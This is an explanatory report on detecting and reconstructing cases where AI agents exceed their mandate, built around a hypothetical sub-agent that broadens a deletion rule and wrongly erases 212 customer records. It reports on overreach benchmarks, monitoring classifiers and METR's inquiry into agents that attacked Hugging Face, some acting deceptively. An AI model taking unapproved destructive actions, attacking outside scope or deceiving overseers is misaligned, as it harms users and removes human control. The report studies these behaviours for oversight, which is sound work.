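When a company must erase the entry itself, the draft requires it to leave a "tombstone", which keeps the original's identifier, time and hash and adds the date of deletion and the reason. The chain still passes its check, and a reviewer can see that an entry once existed, but she can't tell whether the company had a good reason to remove it. If a tombstone replaced E6, the record would lose the only entry that contains the wider rule.

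Crosby and Wallach's tree can limit this by letting a company delete old entries under a rule agreed in advance and then prove that it deleted nothing else. If the rule covered customer rows but not scripts or approvals, the company could erase Maria's details on request, and an auditor could still confirm that E6 was there.

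## Detecting when an agent exceeds its mandate

Even if the trail is complete and unaltered, the problem at E6 can go unnoticed. A person or a program still has to compare sub-agent B's script with the plan Dana approved, preferably before E7.

### Three limits

Overreach, as defined earlier, is an action outside every human decision in force at the time. If Dana looked at the 212 deletions a day later and accepted them, that would be a new decision. The deletions would still be overreach, because nobody had decided on them when the script ran.

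Three different limits apply to an agent's actions:

| Limit | In the clean-up | Where a reviewer can find it | The 212 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What permissions allow | Any Python script, and any change Dana's account can make | Settings and access rights | Inside |
| What someone asked for or approved | Remove duplicates, matching on email and keeping the newer record | Dana's conversation with agent A | Outside |
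| What the person wanted | One record for each real customer | Nowhere, except as far as she said it | Outside |

Access logs record only permission checks. PostgreSQL checked that Dana's account could delete customer records, and the agents' software checked that Omar had allowed Python scripts. Both checks passed, so neither log shows a violation. But Omar's rule only allowed the script to run, so it didn't authorize the wider match.

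What Dana approved can also differ from what she wanted. Suppose a married couple shared one email address. The approved rule would delete one of their records, which Dana wouldn't want, but B would not have overreached because the fault would be in the plan. If the wider rule had instead caught a real duplicate, such as a customer who signed up with two addresses, B would still have overreached even though Dana would be pleased with the result.

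An action the agent wasn't authorized to take should count as overreach even if it helps, because whether it helped is often clear only afterwards, and a check before E7 can't wait for that. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived some threads and deleted a few promotions. Although she loses nothing important, the agent overreached because she had asked only for suggestions.

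In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formally define an overeager action, a concept close to exceeding a mandate. An action is overeager if it falls outside what the prompt authorises, "explicitly or implicitly", and either changes something or reads from a place listed in advance as sensitive. The difficulty is mainly in deciding what a prompt implicitly authorises.

### Rules checked before a tool call

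The most direct method is to check each tool call against fixed rules and block any call that breaks them. Besanson calls this a pre-action gate in the SARC design.

A rule such as "ask again before deleting more than 1,000 customers" would have stopped E7, but also the 1,028 deletions that Dana approved. A better rule would require every record on the deletion list to have a newer record with the same email address. The customer system could check this against its own table without reading B's script, and 212 records would fail. To apply the rule, the system needs the record numbers and the state of the table before the deletion. The trail should keep the rule, the result and the approval behind the rule.

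The weakness is that someone has to write the rule between E4 and E7, for a job the company may never run again. Besanson tested his design on a simulated purchasing task, where the same rules applied to many purchases. The design let through no violations of hard rules when the rules were exactly right. In other runs, violations rose with errors in the rules or their enforcement.

Rules that check only the command can also miss its side effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool. The agent ran exactly that command, but the tool also overwrote a source file. In another case, a requested database command also dropped three tables. The paper proposes running the command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and giving the approver a short report of its effects. Running B's script on a copy of the customer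 table would likewise produce the list of 1,240 records for the email rule to check.

### Replaying the log against the plan

Conformance checking comes from process mining, a field that studies business processes through their logs. According to *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025), every version needs an event log and a model of the intended process, and finds where the two differ. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) describes the leading technique, which adds and removes steps until the log fits the model. Applied to the clean-up, it could give this:

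| Approved plan | Log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find records with the same email | Find records with the same email | Match |
| (no step) | Find records with the same surname and postcode | In the log only |
| Delete the older record | Delete the older record | Match |

The log fits the plan once the software removes one step. A common score for the fit is 1 minus the ratio of mismatched steps to the number there would be if nothing matched. Here that gives 1 − 1/5, or 0.8, which sounds like a small deviation, so the list of mismatches is more useful than the score.

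Process mining usually follows one case at a time, such as an order or a patient. If the company treated each customer record as a case and required an email match before each deletion, the check would clear 1,028 cases and flag 212.

All this depends on what the log contains. If it lists only "write script, run script, delete records", the replay shows nothing wrong. *AgentLTL* (2026), which adapts conformance checking to AI agents, records each tool call as an event of a defined type. In its opening example, an agent gives the same answer in two runs but looks nothing up in one of them, which a check of the answers alone would miss.

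A hospital or factory may have a standard process to compare with, but Dana's plan is one sentence that someone has to turn into steps. Agents also reach the same result by different routes, so requiring a strict sequence would flag many harmless steps. *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* (2026) uses a looser test, which checks that every required step occurs and no explicitly disallowed step does. E6 would pass because Dana never thought to forbid matching on surnames. To catch it, the company would have to record her plan as "email only".

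### Asking what led to the action

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, use a dependency graph to check the history behind an action. Their system, PCAS, works in four steps:

1. Software around the agents records messages, tool calls and results, with links from each event to the earlier ones that informed it.
2. When an agent proposes an action, a monitor collects everything the action depends on, directly or through other events. This is the action's "backward slice".
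3. The monitor applies the company's rules to the slice. The action goes ahead only if at least one rule allows it and none forbids it.
4. If the monitor blocks the action, it returns the reason to the agent, which can try something else.

One rule blocks a flight booking with checked bags unless the customer asked for bags. Without PCAS, Claude Opus 4.5 added bags in four of five runs although the customer had declined them. With PCAS, all five runs succeeded.

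With PCAS, the share of successful runs rose from 48% to 93% across six customer-service tasks and three models, with 90 runs in each condition. In the runs without PCAS, the agents had the policy in their prompts. The few failures with PCAS were mistakes such as leaving out a passenger, and none broke a rule. But Palumbo and colleagues chose tasks that tend to provoke violations and wrote rules to suit them, with help from an AI agent. The results therefore show how well enforcement works once someone has written the right rules, but not how easily a company could write them for a new task.

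For the clean-up, an obvious rule is to let a script delete customers only if it depends on an approval from Dana. This would catch agent A if it started work before she answered, but it would miss E6, because B's script does depend on her approval. To catch E6, the rule would also have to compare the matching columns in the script with those in the plan, so the company would need code to extract both. PCAS similarly extracts a customer's reason for cancelling from the conversation.

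The graph is also coarse, because an action usually depends on the latest message in the agent's history and, through it, on everything earlier. The slice for E7 would contain both Dana's plan and any customer records B had looked at, without showing which led to the surname rule. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two graphs, one for who passed authority to whom and one for where information came from, and checking both at each tool call. Dana's approval would then appear in the information graph as something B used, and in the authority graph as permission for email matches only.

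### A model that compares the action with the request

Anthropic's auto mode classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and judges whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic first removes the agent's explanations and the tools' outputs so that neither can cause a wrong verdict. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to evaluate the script. Its instructions treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, it should block E7 even without a rule about email addresses.

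Sub-agents make this harder. In B's session, the instruction from A takes the place of the user's message. If A wrote only "write and run a script that removes duplicate customers", a classifier monitoring B couldn't check the script against the email condition. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when one agent hands work to another, and again when the work comes back. But at E5 the script doesn't exist yet, and by the time B reports back, the customer records have already been deleted. The record B works from should include Dana's approved plan, word for word.

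### Vague requests

Each method needs a clear mandate to compare the action with, and people often don't give one. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only local ones. In another, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name.

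People disagree about whether an agent should go ahead or hold back. For *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer science students judged this in 156 short scenarios where an agent proposes an action. Their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Some scenarios came in pairs that differed only in the user's request. In one pair, the agent proposes moving a meeting to 3 PM. The user had asked for that change in one version, and only for a report on the next day's calendar conflicts in the other. When the request didn't include the action, willingness to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points across all ten models, while the students' votes to act fell only from 81% to 53%. A model used as a detector might therefore flag actions that many users would accept.

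Better logging can't settle a dispute over what an ambiguous instruction allowed. If Dana had asked only for "duplicates" to be removed and had never approved a plan, a reviewer couldn't tell from the record whether surname matching was within the mandate. The verdict would have to be "undecidable", and any yes or no from a detector would be a guess. More explicit instructions can help, since the three models that Pochampally tested on written rules followed them with 97% to 100% accuracy.

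The agent could also ask the user. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents overreached in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after adjustment for the model, the software and the type of task. Asking may still not be the cause, and the simulated user always answered consistently, which a busy person may not.

A company can't count on agents to ask, though. Every model in Pochampally's study asked less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. This is a reason to assign the check to something other than the working agent.

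### How often agents overreach in tests

Zhang and colleagues started from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and built 286 tasks, each with a list of actions outside the mandate. The test environment didn't block those actions, because being able to delete a file is different from having permission to delete it. Four models worked on every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for 6,864 runs.

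The agents overreached in 19.2% of runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for one setup of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for one setup of GLM 5.3. Several of the detailed results matter for detection:

- Among runs that completed the task, 19.1% included overreach, so a finished task is no sign that the agent kept to its mandate.
- More reasoning effort made almost no difference (19.1% against 19.3%).
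- In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led to more overreach than planted malicious instructions did (23.5% against 17.6%). A detector built only to find attacks would miss much of it.
- Over a third of the overreach (36.6%) was in tasks where it caused no direct safety or privacy harm, so a detector that looks for harm would miss that too.

The tasks copy situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so the 19.2% isn't an estimate for everyday use. The study also counted only the actions on its lists. A model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with its verdict on overreach in 97.

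Qu and colleagues tested coding agents on 500 harmless requests, in about 7,500 runs with permission prompts switched off. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder, and it also deletes the only copy of the production passwords. The software around the model made a large difference to how often the agent overreached. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, and in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code.

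The wording of the request also mattered. Qu and colleagues tested Claude Code running GLM-4.6 on 76 paired scenarios. It never overreached when the prompt stated what the user consented to, but it overreached in 17.1% of runs when they removed that statement. In a larger and more varied set of scenarios, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points.

One detector applies fixed rules to a log of shell commands, the agent's own event stream, and copies of the files from before and after the run. It needs all of these because a shell log doesn't record edits that an agent makes with its built-in tools. In 50 runs that a person also judged, it caught every case of overreach the person found, but about a quarter of its alarms were false by the person's verdicts.

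*ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) gives agents 30 security-testing tasks that can be completed only by leaving the stated scope, so an agent that completes one must have overreached. Only the unsuccessful runs require a model to judge whether the agent left the scope along the way.

### Anthropic's regraded sessions

Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10.

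One scale measured harm. A score of 0 meant a reversible change in the user's own workspace, 7 meant damage as severe as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. With both scores, Anthropic could separate harm users had requested from harm the agent had added.

Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action at severity level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level tested.

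These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such actions are across all sessions. The comparison between the two modes is also uncertain. Auto mode was still optional, so the people who chose it may have done different work. The safety systems may also have flagged different kinds of session in each mode. If they flagged auto mode sessions for attempts that the classifier then blocked, those harmless sessions would lower the auto mode percentage. Anthropic's article doesn't report the number of sessions or any check of the model's grades against human grades.

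The grades don't quite measure overreach either. In a manually approved session, the user may have clicked "yes" to the harmful command, which is a human decision even if the user never asked for the command and barely read it. In other sessions, a rule like Omar's may have allowed the command. Both cases would get the same grade even though they differ in who decided.

E7 would score about 7 for harm. Its score for explicitness is harder to predict, because Dana did ask for deletions. A grader that treated E7 as one action might mark all of it as requested, so grading each group of records separately would be better.

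### False alarms

Overreach is probably rare among an agent's individual actions, which makes even a good detector hard to use. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, 10 of which are overreach, and a detector finds 90% of the overreach and wrongly flags 1% of the other actions. It would flag about 109 actions, of which only 9 would be overreach.

- It flags 9 of the 10 overreaches.
- It also flags 1% of the other 9,990 actions, which is about 100.
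- So 9 of about 109 alarms are real, or one in twelve.

A reviewer who spent five minutes on each alarm would need nine hours to find nine overreaches. After a day of this, she might dismiss alarms by habit, much as the paid testers approved dangerous commands.

Anthropic's classifier shows how much the false alarm rate matters. A fast filter flags actions, and a slower reasoning step then examines the flagged ones. The table applies Anthropic's measured error rates to the same 10,000 actions.

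| Detector | Overreach found | Other actions flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Fast filter alone | 93.4% | 8.5% | 9 | 849 | 1% |
| Filter and slower reasoning | 83% | 0.4% | 8 | 40 | 17% |

The slower stage misses more overreach but removes about 95% of the false alarms. The detection rates come from only 52 real cases, so they are rough.

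Benchmarks can make a detector look much better than it would be in practice. If 19.2% of cases were overreach, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests, about 96% of the example detector's alarms would be correct. To learn how a detector will perform, a company has to test it on its own ordinary traffic.

A rule taken from an approved plan is less prone to this problem. The email check at E7 tests the condition Dana set, so it would rarely flag a deletion she had approved. It would still produce 212 alarms, but if the software grouped them by cause, Dana could settle them all by answering one question about surnames and postcodes.

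## Reconstructing who decided what after the event

Suppose Ruth Okafor calls the company a month after the clean-up because it no longer has her on file. An investigator who had no part in the work has to find out why her record disappeared and whose decision removed it.

### Working backwards from the harm

She can do this in five steps:

1. Define the harm as a list of affected items, and separate them from items that the same action handled correctly.
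2. Follow dependencies back from the harm to the action that caused it, then to whatever that action used, and so on.
3. Mark each choice point, where someone or something could have settled a matter differently.
4. For each choice, find who proposed it and who settled it. Then search forward for anyone who later reversed or corrected it.
5. If the record doesn't answer a question, write that down instead of guessing.

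The reconstruction starts with the harm because the harm determines which details matter. Ruth's record is missing, so anything that affects how records match is important, even though the clean-up looks like a series of ordinary events when read forward from E1.

The database log contains one command that deleted 1,240 rows. To find out which rows, the investigator compares a backup from before the deletion with one from just after it, then applies the approved email rule to the missing records. Of these, 1,028 have a newer record with the same email address, and 212, including Ruth's, don't. If the script had stored lineage tokens, the investigator could have separated the two groups without a backup.

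The deletion used sub-agent B's script, so she opens the saved copy and finds the surname and postcode rule. B wrote the script after an instruction from agent A, which had Dana's approval for a plan. She searches these records for "surname" and "postcode", and the words first appear in B's output. The records also link the script to Omar's standing permission, which allowed the software to run it without further approval.

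| Choice, from last to first | Proposed by | Settled by | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also match on surname and postcode (E6) | Sub-agent B | Sub-agent B | Why B did it |
| What to tell B about the plan (E5) | Agent A | Agent A | Whether A passed on "email only", if its message is missing |
| Match on email, keep the newer record (E4) | Agent A | Dana | Whether she thought about other rules |
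| Remove duplicates (E2) | Dana | Dana | Nothing relevant |
| Run any Python script without asking (E1) | Omar | Omar | Whether he had deletions in mind |

For each choice, she can ask whether the 212 records would still exist if that choice had gone the other way. They would still exist if Dana had never asked for a clean-up, or if B had kept the email rule. They might if Omar's rule hadn't let the script run unseen. This test picks out several choices, so she then asks which of them made the 212 different from the other 1,028. Only the wider matching rule did.

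Gaps in the record need careful wording because an empty entry can mean that nothing happened or that nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of coverage can't distinguish the two, and suggest that software may need to mark the start and end of each stage. If the company's software wrote "no review requested" before it ran a script, the investigator could report that nobody reviewed B's script. Without that entry, she could report only that she found no record of a review.

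The reason for a decision may stay unknown even if every event is on record. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* cites Kalinin and colleagues, who reconstructed the work of scanning microscopes from event records but couldn't fully recover the reasons for decisions. The X-ray team therefore kept the conversations as well as the events.

### An audit of three X-ray experiments

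The experiments took place in New York state at a synchrotron, an accelerator that produces intense X-rays. One scientist directed a team of AI agents to map how tiny particles pack together in thin films. A lead agent passed work to others that ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and reported the results. The agents ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.8. The scientist and the agents exchanged 4,794 messages over three sessions and more than 50 active hours, and the system kept all of them.

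Afterwards, an audit pipeline built on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, worked out who had contributed what:

1. **Labelling.** The model labelled the purpose of each message, such as an idea, a decision, a finding or a correction, without seeing who had sent it. Otherwise it might have treated anything from the scientist as a decision.
2. **Extraction.** Two separate passes listed the contributions in each relevant message. The pipeline kept a contribution if both passes found it. If only one did, two of three verifiers had to confirm it.
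3. **Linking.** The pipeline proposed links, for example that a decision took up an earlier idea. Each link needed the support of two of three verifiers.
4. **Settlement.** The pipeline searched forward from each idea for the message that decided it, back from each decision for the ideas it settled, and forward again for reversals.
5. **Effects.** It linked decisions to the code edits that carried them out, and those edits to later results.

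| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 467 | 696 | 470 |
| Made by the scientist | 38% | 31% | 35% |
| Made by the lead agent | 53% | 58% | 58% |
| Used another participant's input | 52% | 44% | 49% |
| No link to any earlier input | 12% | 15% | 10% |
| Error corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Involved two or more participants | 61% | 68% | 59% |

The input that decisions used from other participants was mostly ideas, with a smaller share of findings and corrections. The "no link" row marks the gaps, about one decision in eight, where the pipeline found no earlier input and no sign that the decider had raised the matter in the same message.

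The amount someone wrote was a poor guide to their influence. The scientist produced less than 1% of the text but made about a third of the decisions. Of the decisions made by someone other than the idea's proposer, the scientist made slightly more than half. Between 48% and 61% of the scientist's ideas led to a code edit, compared with 36% to 45% of the lead agent's and 25% to 30% of the other agents'.

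One correction resembles Dana's case. The lead agent confirmed that a software setting allowed measurements as close as 0.01 mm apart, but the scientist noticed on a plot that the positions still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The agent that chose the positions then corrected its code. The lead agent had checked the setting but not its effect, much as a reviewer could confirm that Dana approved an email rule without looking at the script.

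The percentages come from one scientist, one instrument and one set of agents, so another team's could be quite different. The method is easier to transfer, provided the team keeps complete transcripts.

### Models that audit models

These conversations had no answer key, so the researchers compared the pipeline with human annotators and two OpenAI models, without treating any of them as ground truth.

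The hardest test required the whole chain to be correct, including every link and the name attached to each step.

| | Human annotator | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction chains accepted | 18 of 21 (86%) | 330 of 392 (84%) | 310 of 392 (79%) |
| Decision chains accepted | 8 of 13 (62%) | 390 of 450 (87%) | 377 of 450 (84%) |

The main results changed little when the researchers counted only the chains that both OpenAI models accepted. The share of decisions that used someone else's input fell to between 37% and 46%, and the share of corrections with several participants was 58% to 70%.

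The human result for decisions is less reassuring. The annotator judged only 13 decision chains, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 86%. Each OpenAI model accepted 12 of those 13 chains but agreed with the annotator on only seven. The two models agreed with each other on 411 of the 450 decision chains.

The pattern was similar for message labels. On 60 messages, chosen to include some hard ones, Cohen's kappa between the pipeline and the two human annotators was 0.44 and 0.48, about the same as between the two humans (0.47). Kappa between the pipeline and the OpenAI models was about 0.7. The models may apply written definitions more consistently than people do, or they may share mistakes that people don't make, and agreement among models isn't enough to tell which.

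Shared mistakes also weaken the rule that two of three verifiers must agree, because all three were the same model with differently worded instructions. Suppose each verifier wrongly accepts 10% of false links. A majority would then accept 2.8% of false links if the verifiers' errors were independent, but 10%, the same as a single verifier, if they always made the same errors. The real figure is probably in between.

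The best remedy is for people to check a larger random sample. With 100 decision chains instead of 13, the uncertainty around a 62% acceptance rate would shrink to about ten percentage points either way. If an investigation concerns one incident rather than an average, a person should read every link that the conclusion depends on. For the 212 records, those links are a one-sentence plan, A's instruction and one script.

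### Measuring how much of the chain survives

Nian and colleagues propose two measures for the chain of responsibility behind an agent's actions. Attribution completeness is the share of actions for which an auditor can recover the full chain. Attribution chain depth is the average length of the chains recovered.

In the clean-up, the full chain for the handover at E5 is Dana and A. For writing the script at E6 it is Dana, A and B, and for the deletion at E7 it is Dana, A, B and the script. A missing chain counts as zero in the table.

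| Record available | Chain for E5 | Chain for E6 | Chain for E7 | Completeness | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database log | None | None | Dana | 0 of 3 | 0.33 |
| B's trace | A | A, B | A, B, script | 0 of 3 | 2 |
| Full trail | Dana, A | Dana, A, B | Dana, A, B, script | 3 of 3 | 3 |

The chains in B's trace are fairly long, but each lacks the person at the start, so completeness is still zero. Nian and colleagues use depth only as a diagnostic and leave it out of their test for whether a system is auditable. Greater depth isn't good in itself, since adding another sub-agent would increase it.

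Even a complete chain is the same for Maria's duplicate and Ruth's record, as are the names in an access token. Omar isn't in the chain, because he gave nobody a task. Nian and colleagues allow for this by replacing the chain with a network when several parties jointly produce an outcome.

The company could apply the same kind of fraction to decisions by calculating the share of deletions for which the record identifies who chose the matching rule. With the full trail, that share is all 1,240. If B's script and trace were lost but the plan and the backups survived, it would be 1,028 of 1,240, or 83%, and the missing 17% would contain every wrongly deleted customer. An investigator should therefore calculate the share separately for the harmful cases, where it would be zero in this example.

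Some evidence can survive even when logs don't. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly adjusts the wording of each agent's output as the agent writes, so that an auditor with the right key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a separate test that removed all agent identifiers, it reached only 21% to 24%, against at most 4% for other methods. These results come from the team that developed the method, and a company has to install it before anything goes wrong. It could help show that B wrote a passage in a report, but not who approved the rule.

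### Asking about one aspect of an action

"Why did this happen?" has several correct answers for Ruth's record. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the auditor ask about one aspect of an action at a time. In its example, an agent cancels a flight reservation. The question "Which policy governed this?" leads to a rule in the agent's instructions, while "Where did the reservation number come from?" leads to the customer's message.

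The answer consists of the source, which is the step where the relevant basis first took effect, and the intermediate evidence, which is the later steps that carried it forward, in order. In Ruth's record, E6 is the source for the question about the matching rule, and E1 is the source for the question about why the script ran without a prompt.

The method doesn't need access to the model that acted. A small open model reads the history and compares the real action with an alternative that leaves out the detail in question, such as cancelling without committing to a reservation number. Software measures how sensitive this comparison is to each word in the history (*a*) and how closely the word relates to the auditor's question (*R*). It then gives the word a weight:

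*w* = *a* · e^(*R*/*τ*)

The lower the setting *τ*, the more a word's closeness to the question matters. Suppose one word has *a* = 2 and *R* = 0.1, and another has *a* = 1 and *R* = 0.3. With *τ* = 0.1, their weights are about 5.4 and 20.1, so the second word, which is closer to the question, ranks first. With *τ* = 1, the weights are about 2.2 and 1.3, and the order reverses. The software adds up the weights in each step, corrects for length, and ranks the steps. Three small models each produce a ranking. If they disagree on the top step, another model picks from their leading candidates.

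Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 questions about simulated agent runs. The questions concern the policy behind an action, the origin of a value, the spread of a failure or the cause of unsafe behaviour. A model drafted the answers and people checked them. On 1,041 questions kept for testing, the system found the right source 64.5% of the time. The best general model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right 60.4% of the time. Stronger models had appeared by late 2026, so an auditor might do better than 60.4% by asking one of them.

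The system still identifies the wrong source for more than a third of questions, and it recovered the exact set of intermediate steps for only about 30%. That is good enough to suggest where an investigator should look first, but her question has to be specific. In one test on fixed actions, the ranking score (1 means the right step always comes first) was 0.67 with the original question and 0.51 with a version that left out which aspect to trace.

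Liu and colleagues warn that their evidence chains describe what is visible in the history, and don't establish what caused the model's behaviour internally or assign responsibility to individuals. If the system returned E4 as the source of the email rule, it would have found where Dana approved the rule, but that would not show that she was at fault, or even that she had time to read the plan.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident

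In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs what the agents did. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

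The original plan was a single two-day visit. The team started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and soon had about 285. To estimate how much was missing, it drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI later repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated coverage at roughly 30%.

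OpenAI then supplied a much broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The team had marked the gap well by putting a number on what it lacked, which helped it get more. In a new sample of 100 messages, the team traced 93 to the exact step that wrote them and six more to a likely agent. About 7% of the transcripts it examined were inaccurate in places.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The team looked for places where an agent had happened to see the real time, and spaced the other steps evenly between them. If step 10 happened at 14:00 and step 30 at 14:10, step 20 would get 14:05. To test this, the team hid known times and estimated them from their neighbours. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times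 tend to cluster, so errors are probably larger in stretches with few of them. An investigator who needs to know whether an approval came before an action should check how far each estimate is from a known time.

**Reading transcripts with AI agents.** Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), so the team relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The agents used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One agent missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

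The team also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. A second analysis agent then suggested that the concern might be overstated, partly because other agents had approved the action. Those agents had no authority to approve it, so a reader who relied on this analysis would have mistaken agreement among agents for permission. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled the investigators, though the investigators noticed no instance of this.

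The agents' instructions limited them to one specified way of solving each task, and the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope, so it counts as overreach. The team could also trace assignments from agent to agent by matching the writers of messages with their readers. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the same coordinating agent.

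The report contains much less about what people decided. It notes that OpenAI deliberately switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's filters for cybersecurity misuse during the test, but its scope excluded whether those filters would have prevented the attack. It also excluded the company's other safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes.

**Scope and access.** OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. They excluded related events before and after those dates, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and how it arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports what METR had wanted for a full investigation, which makes a useful comparison:

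| What METR had asked for | What the inquiry had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Complete transcripts | Most of the relevant activity within the agreed dates |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing, since training was out of scope |
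| Weeks or months | Six days on site, plus time to write |

METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The report opens with a statement that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. OpenAI also limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR took no payment apart from the computing credits.

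Critics objected that an inquiry isn't independent if the company under investigation agrees the questions, can redact the text and decides whether to invite the investigators back. They also thought the team was too small and the range of dates too narrow, and disliked the use of a model that had taken part in the incident. One critic argued that the investigators should have withdrawn when they couldn't examine how the agents' plan began. The authors replied that root causes were out of scope, as the report states.

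METR concedes part of the objection about independence in its report. It writes that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims. The concession matters most for tone and emphasis, and less for results such as the 93 traced messages, where METR explains its method. But outsiders can't repeat those counts without the transcripts.

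## From record to accountability

The investigator can now describe what happened in Ruth Okafor's case, from request to deletion, but nobody has had to answer for it. Nian and colleagues treat accountability as the ability to assign responsibility. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines it more demandingly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is a person or body to whom the actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

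Bovens separates accountability from transparency, which doesn't require anyone in particular to examine the information. If the company keeps a perfect record of the clean-up but nobody has the job of reading it and questioning Dana or Omar, neither of them is accountable. The consequences don't have to be punishments. Bovens avoids the word "sanction" partly because many ombudsmen can't impose sanctions but still get people redress.

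Several forums could ask for an account of the clean-up, and each would apply a different standard. Dana's manager would ask whether she followed procedure. A data protection authority would ask whether the company looked after its customers' data. Ruth would probably want an explanation and her record back.

A forum may also struggle to find the right actor, because outsiders can rarely tell who contributed what inside an organisation. Bovens calls this "the problem of many hands" and describes four ways to deal with it:

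- hold the organisation to account as a single body;
- hold the person at the top to account, and let that person deal with the staff below;
- hold any member to account for everything the organisation did;
- judge each person by what he or she actually contributed.

Bovens finds individual judgement the most morally adequate approach, and it is also the one that most needs an oversight trail. Ruth can hold the company to account with little more than the database log, but the company can't treat Omar and Dana fairly without knowing what each of them decided.

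### Causing, deciding, answering and paying

"Responsible" can mean four things in the question "Who is responsible for deleting Ruth's record?" A party helped to cause the deletion if it might not have happened without something that party did. A party decided on the deletion if that party committed to it. A party is answerable if others can rightly ask it to justify its part, and liable if the law can make it pay compensation or a penalty.

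According to Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024), a person is answerable for a harm, even if she wasn't at fault, when she caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. His example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but he can't dismiss the death as nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care.

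The table applies these distinctions to the 212 wrong deletions. The last column gives likely starting points, since contracts and national laws differ.

| Party | Helped to cause them? | Decided on the wider match? | Answerable for | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | Yes, his rule let the script run unseen | No | Allowing every Python script, and leaving the rule in place | Probably not to customers; perhaps to his employer |
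| Dana | Yes, she asked for the clean-up | No | Her request and the email rule | Probably not to customers; perhaps to her employer if she was careless |
| Their employer | Yes, it gave the agents access to the table | No | The access, the missing checks and the backups | Probably first in line, since the GDPR requires it to protect customer data against accidental loss |
| The agent's provider | Yes, its model produced the wider rule | No | How it trained and tested the model, and what it told customers about the risks | Depends on product law and on its terms, which usually make the customer check the output |

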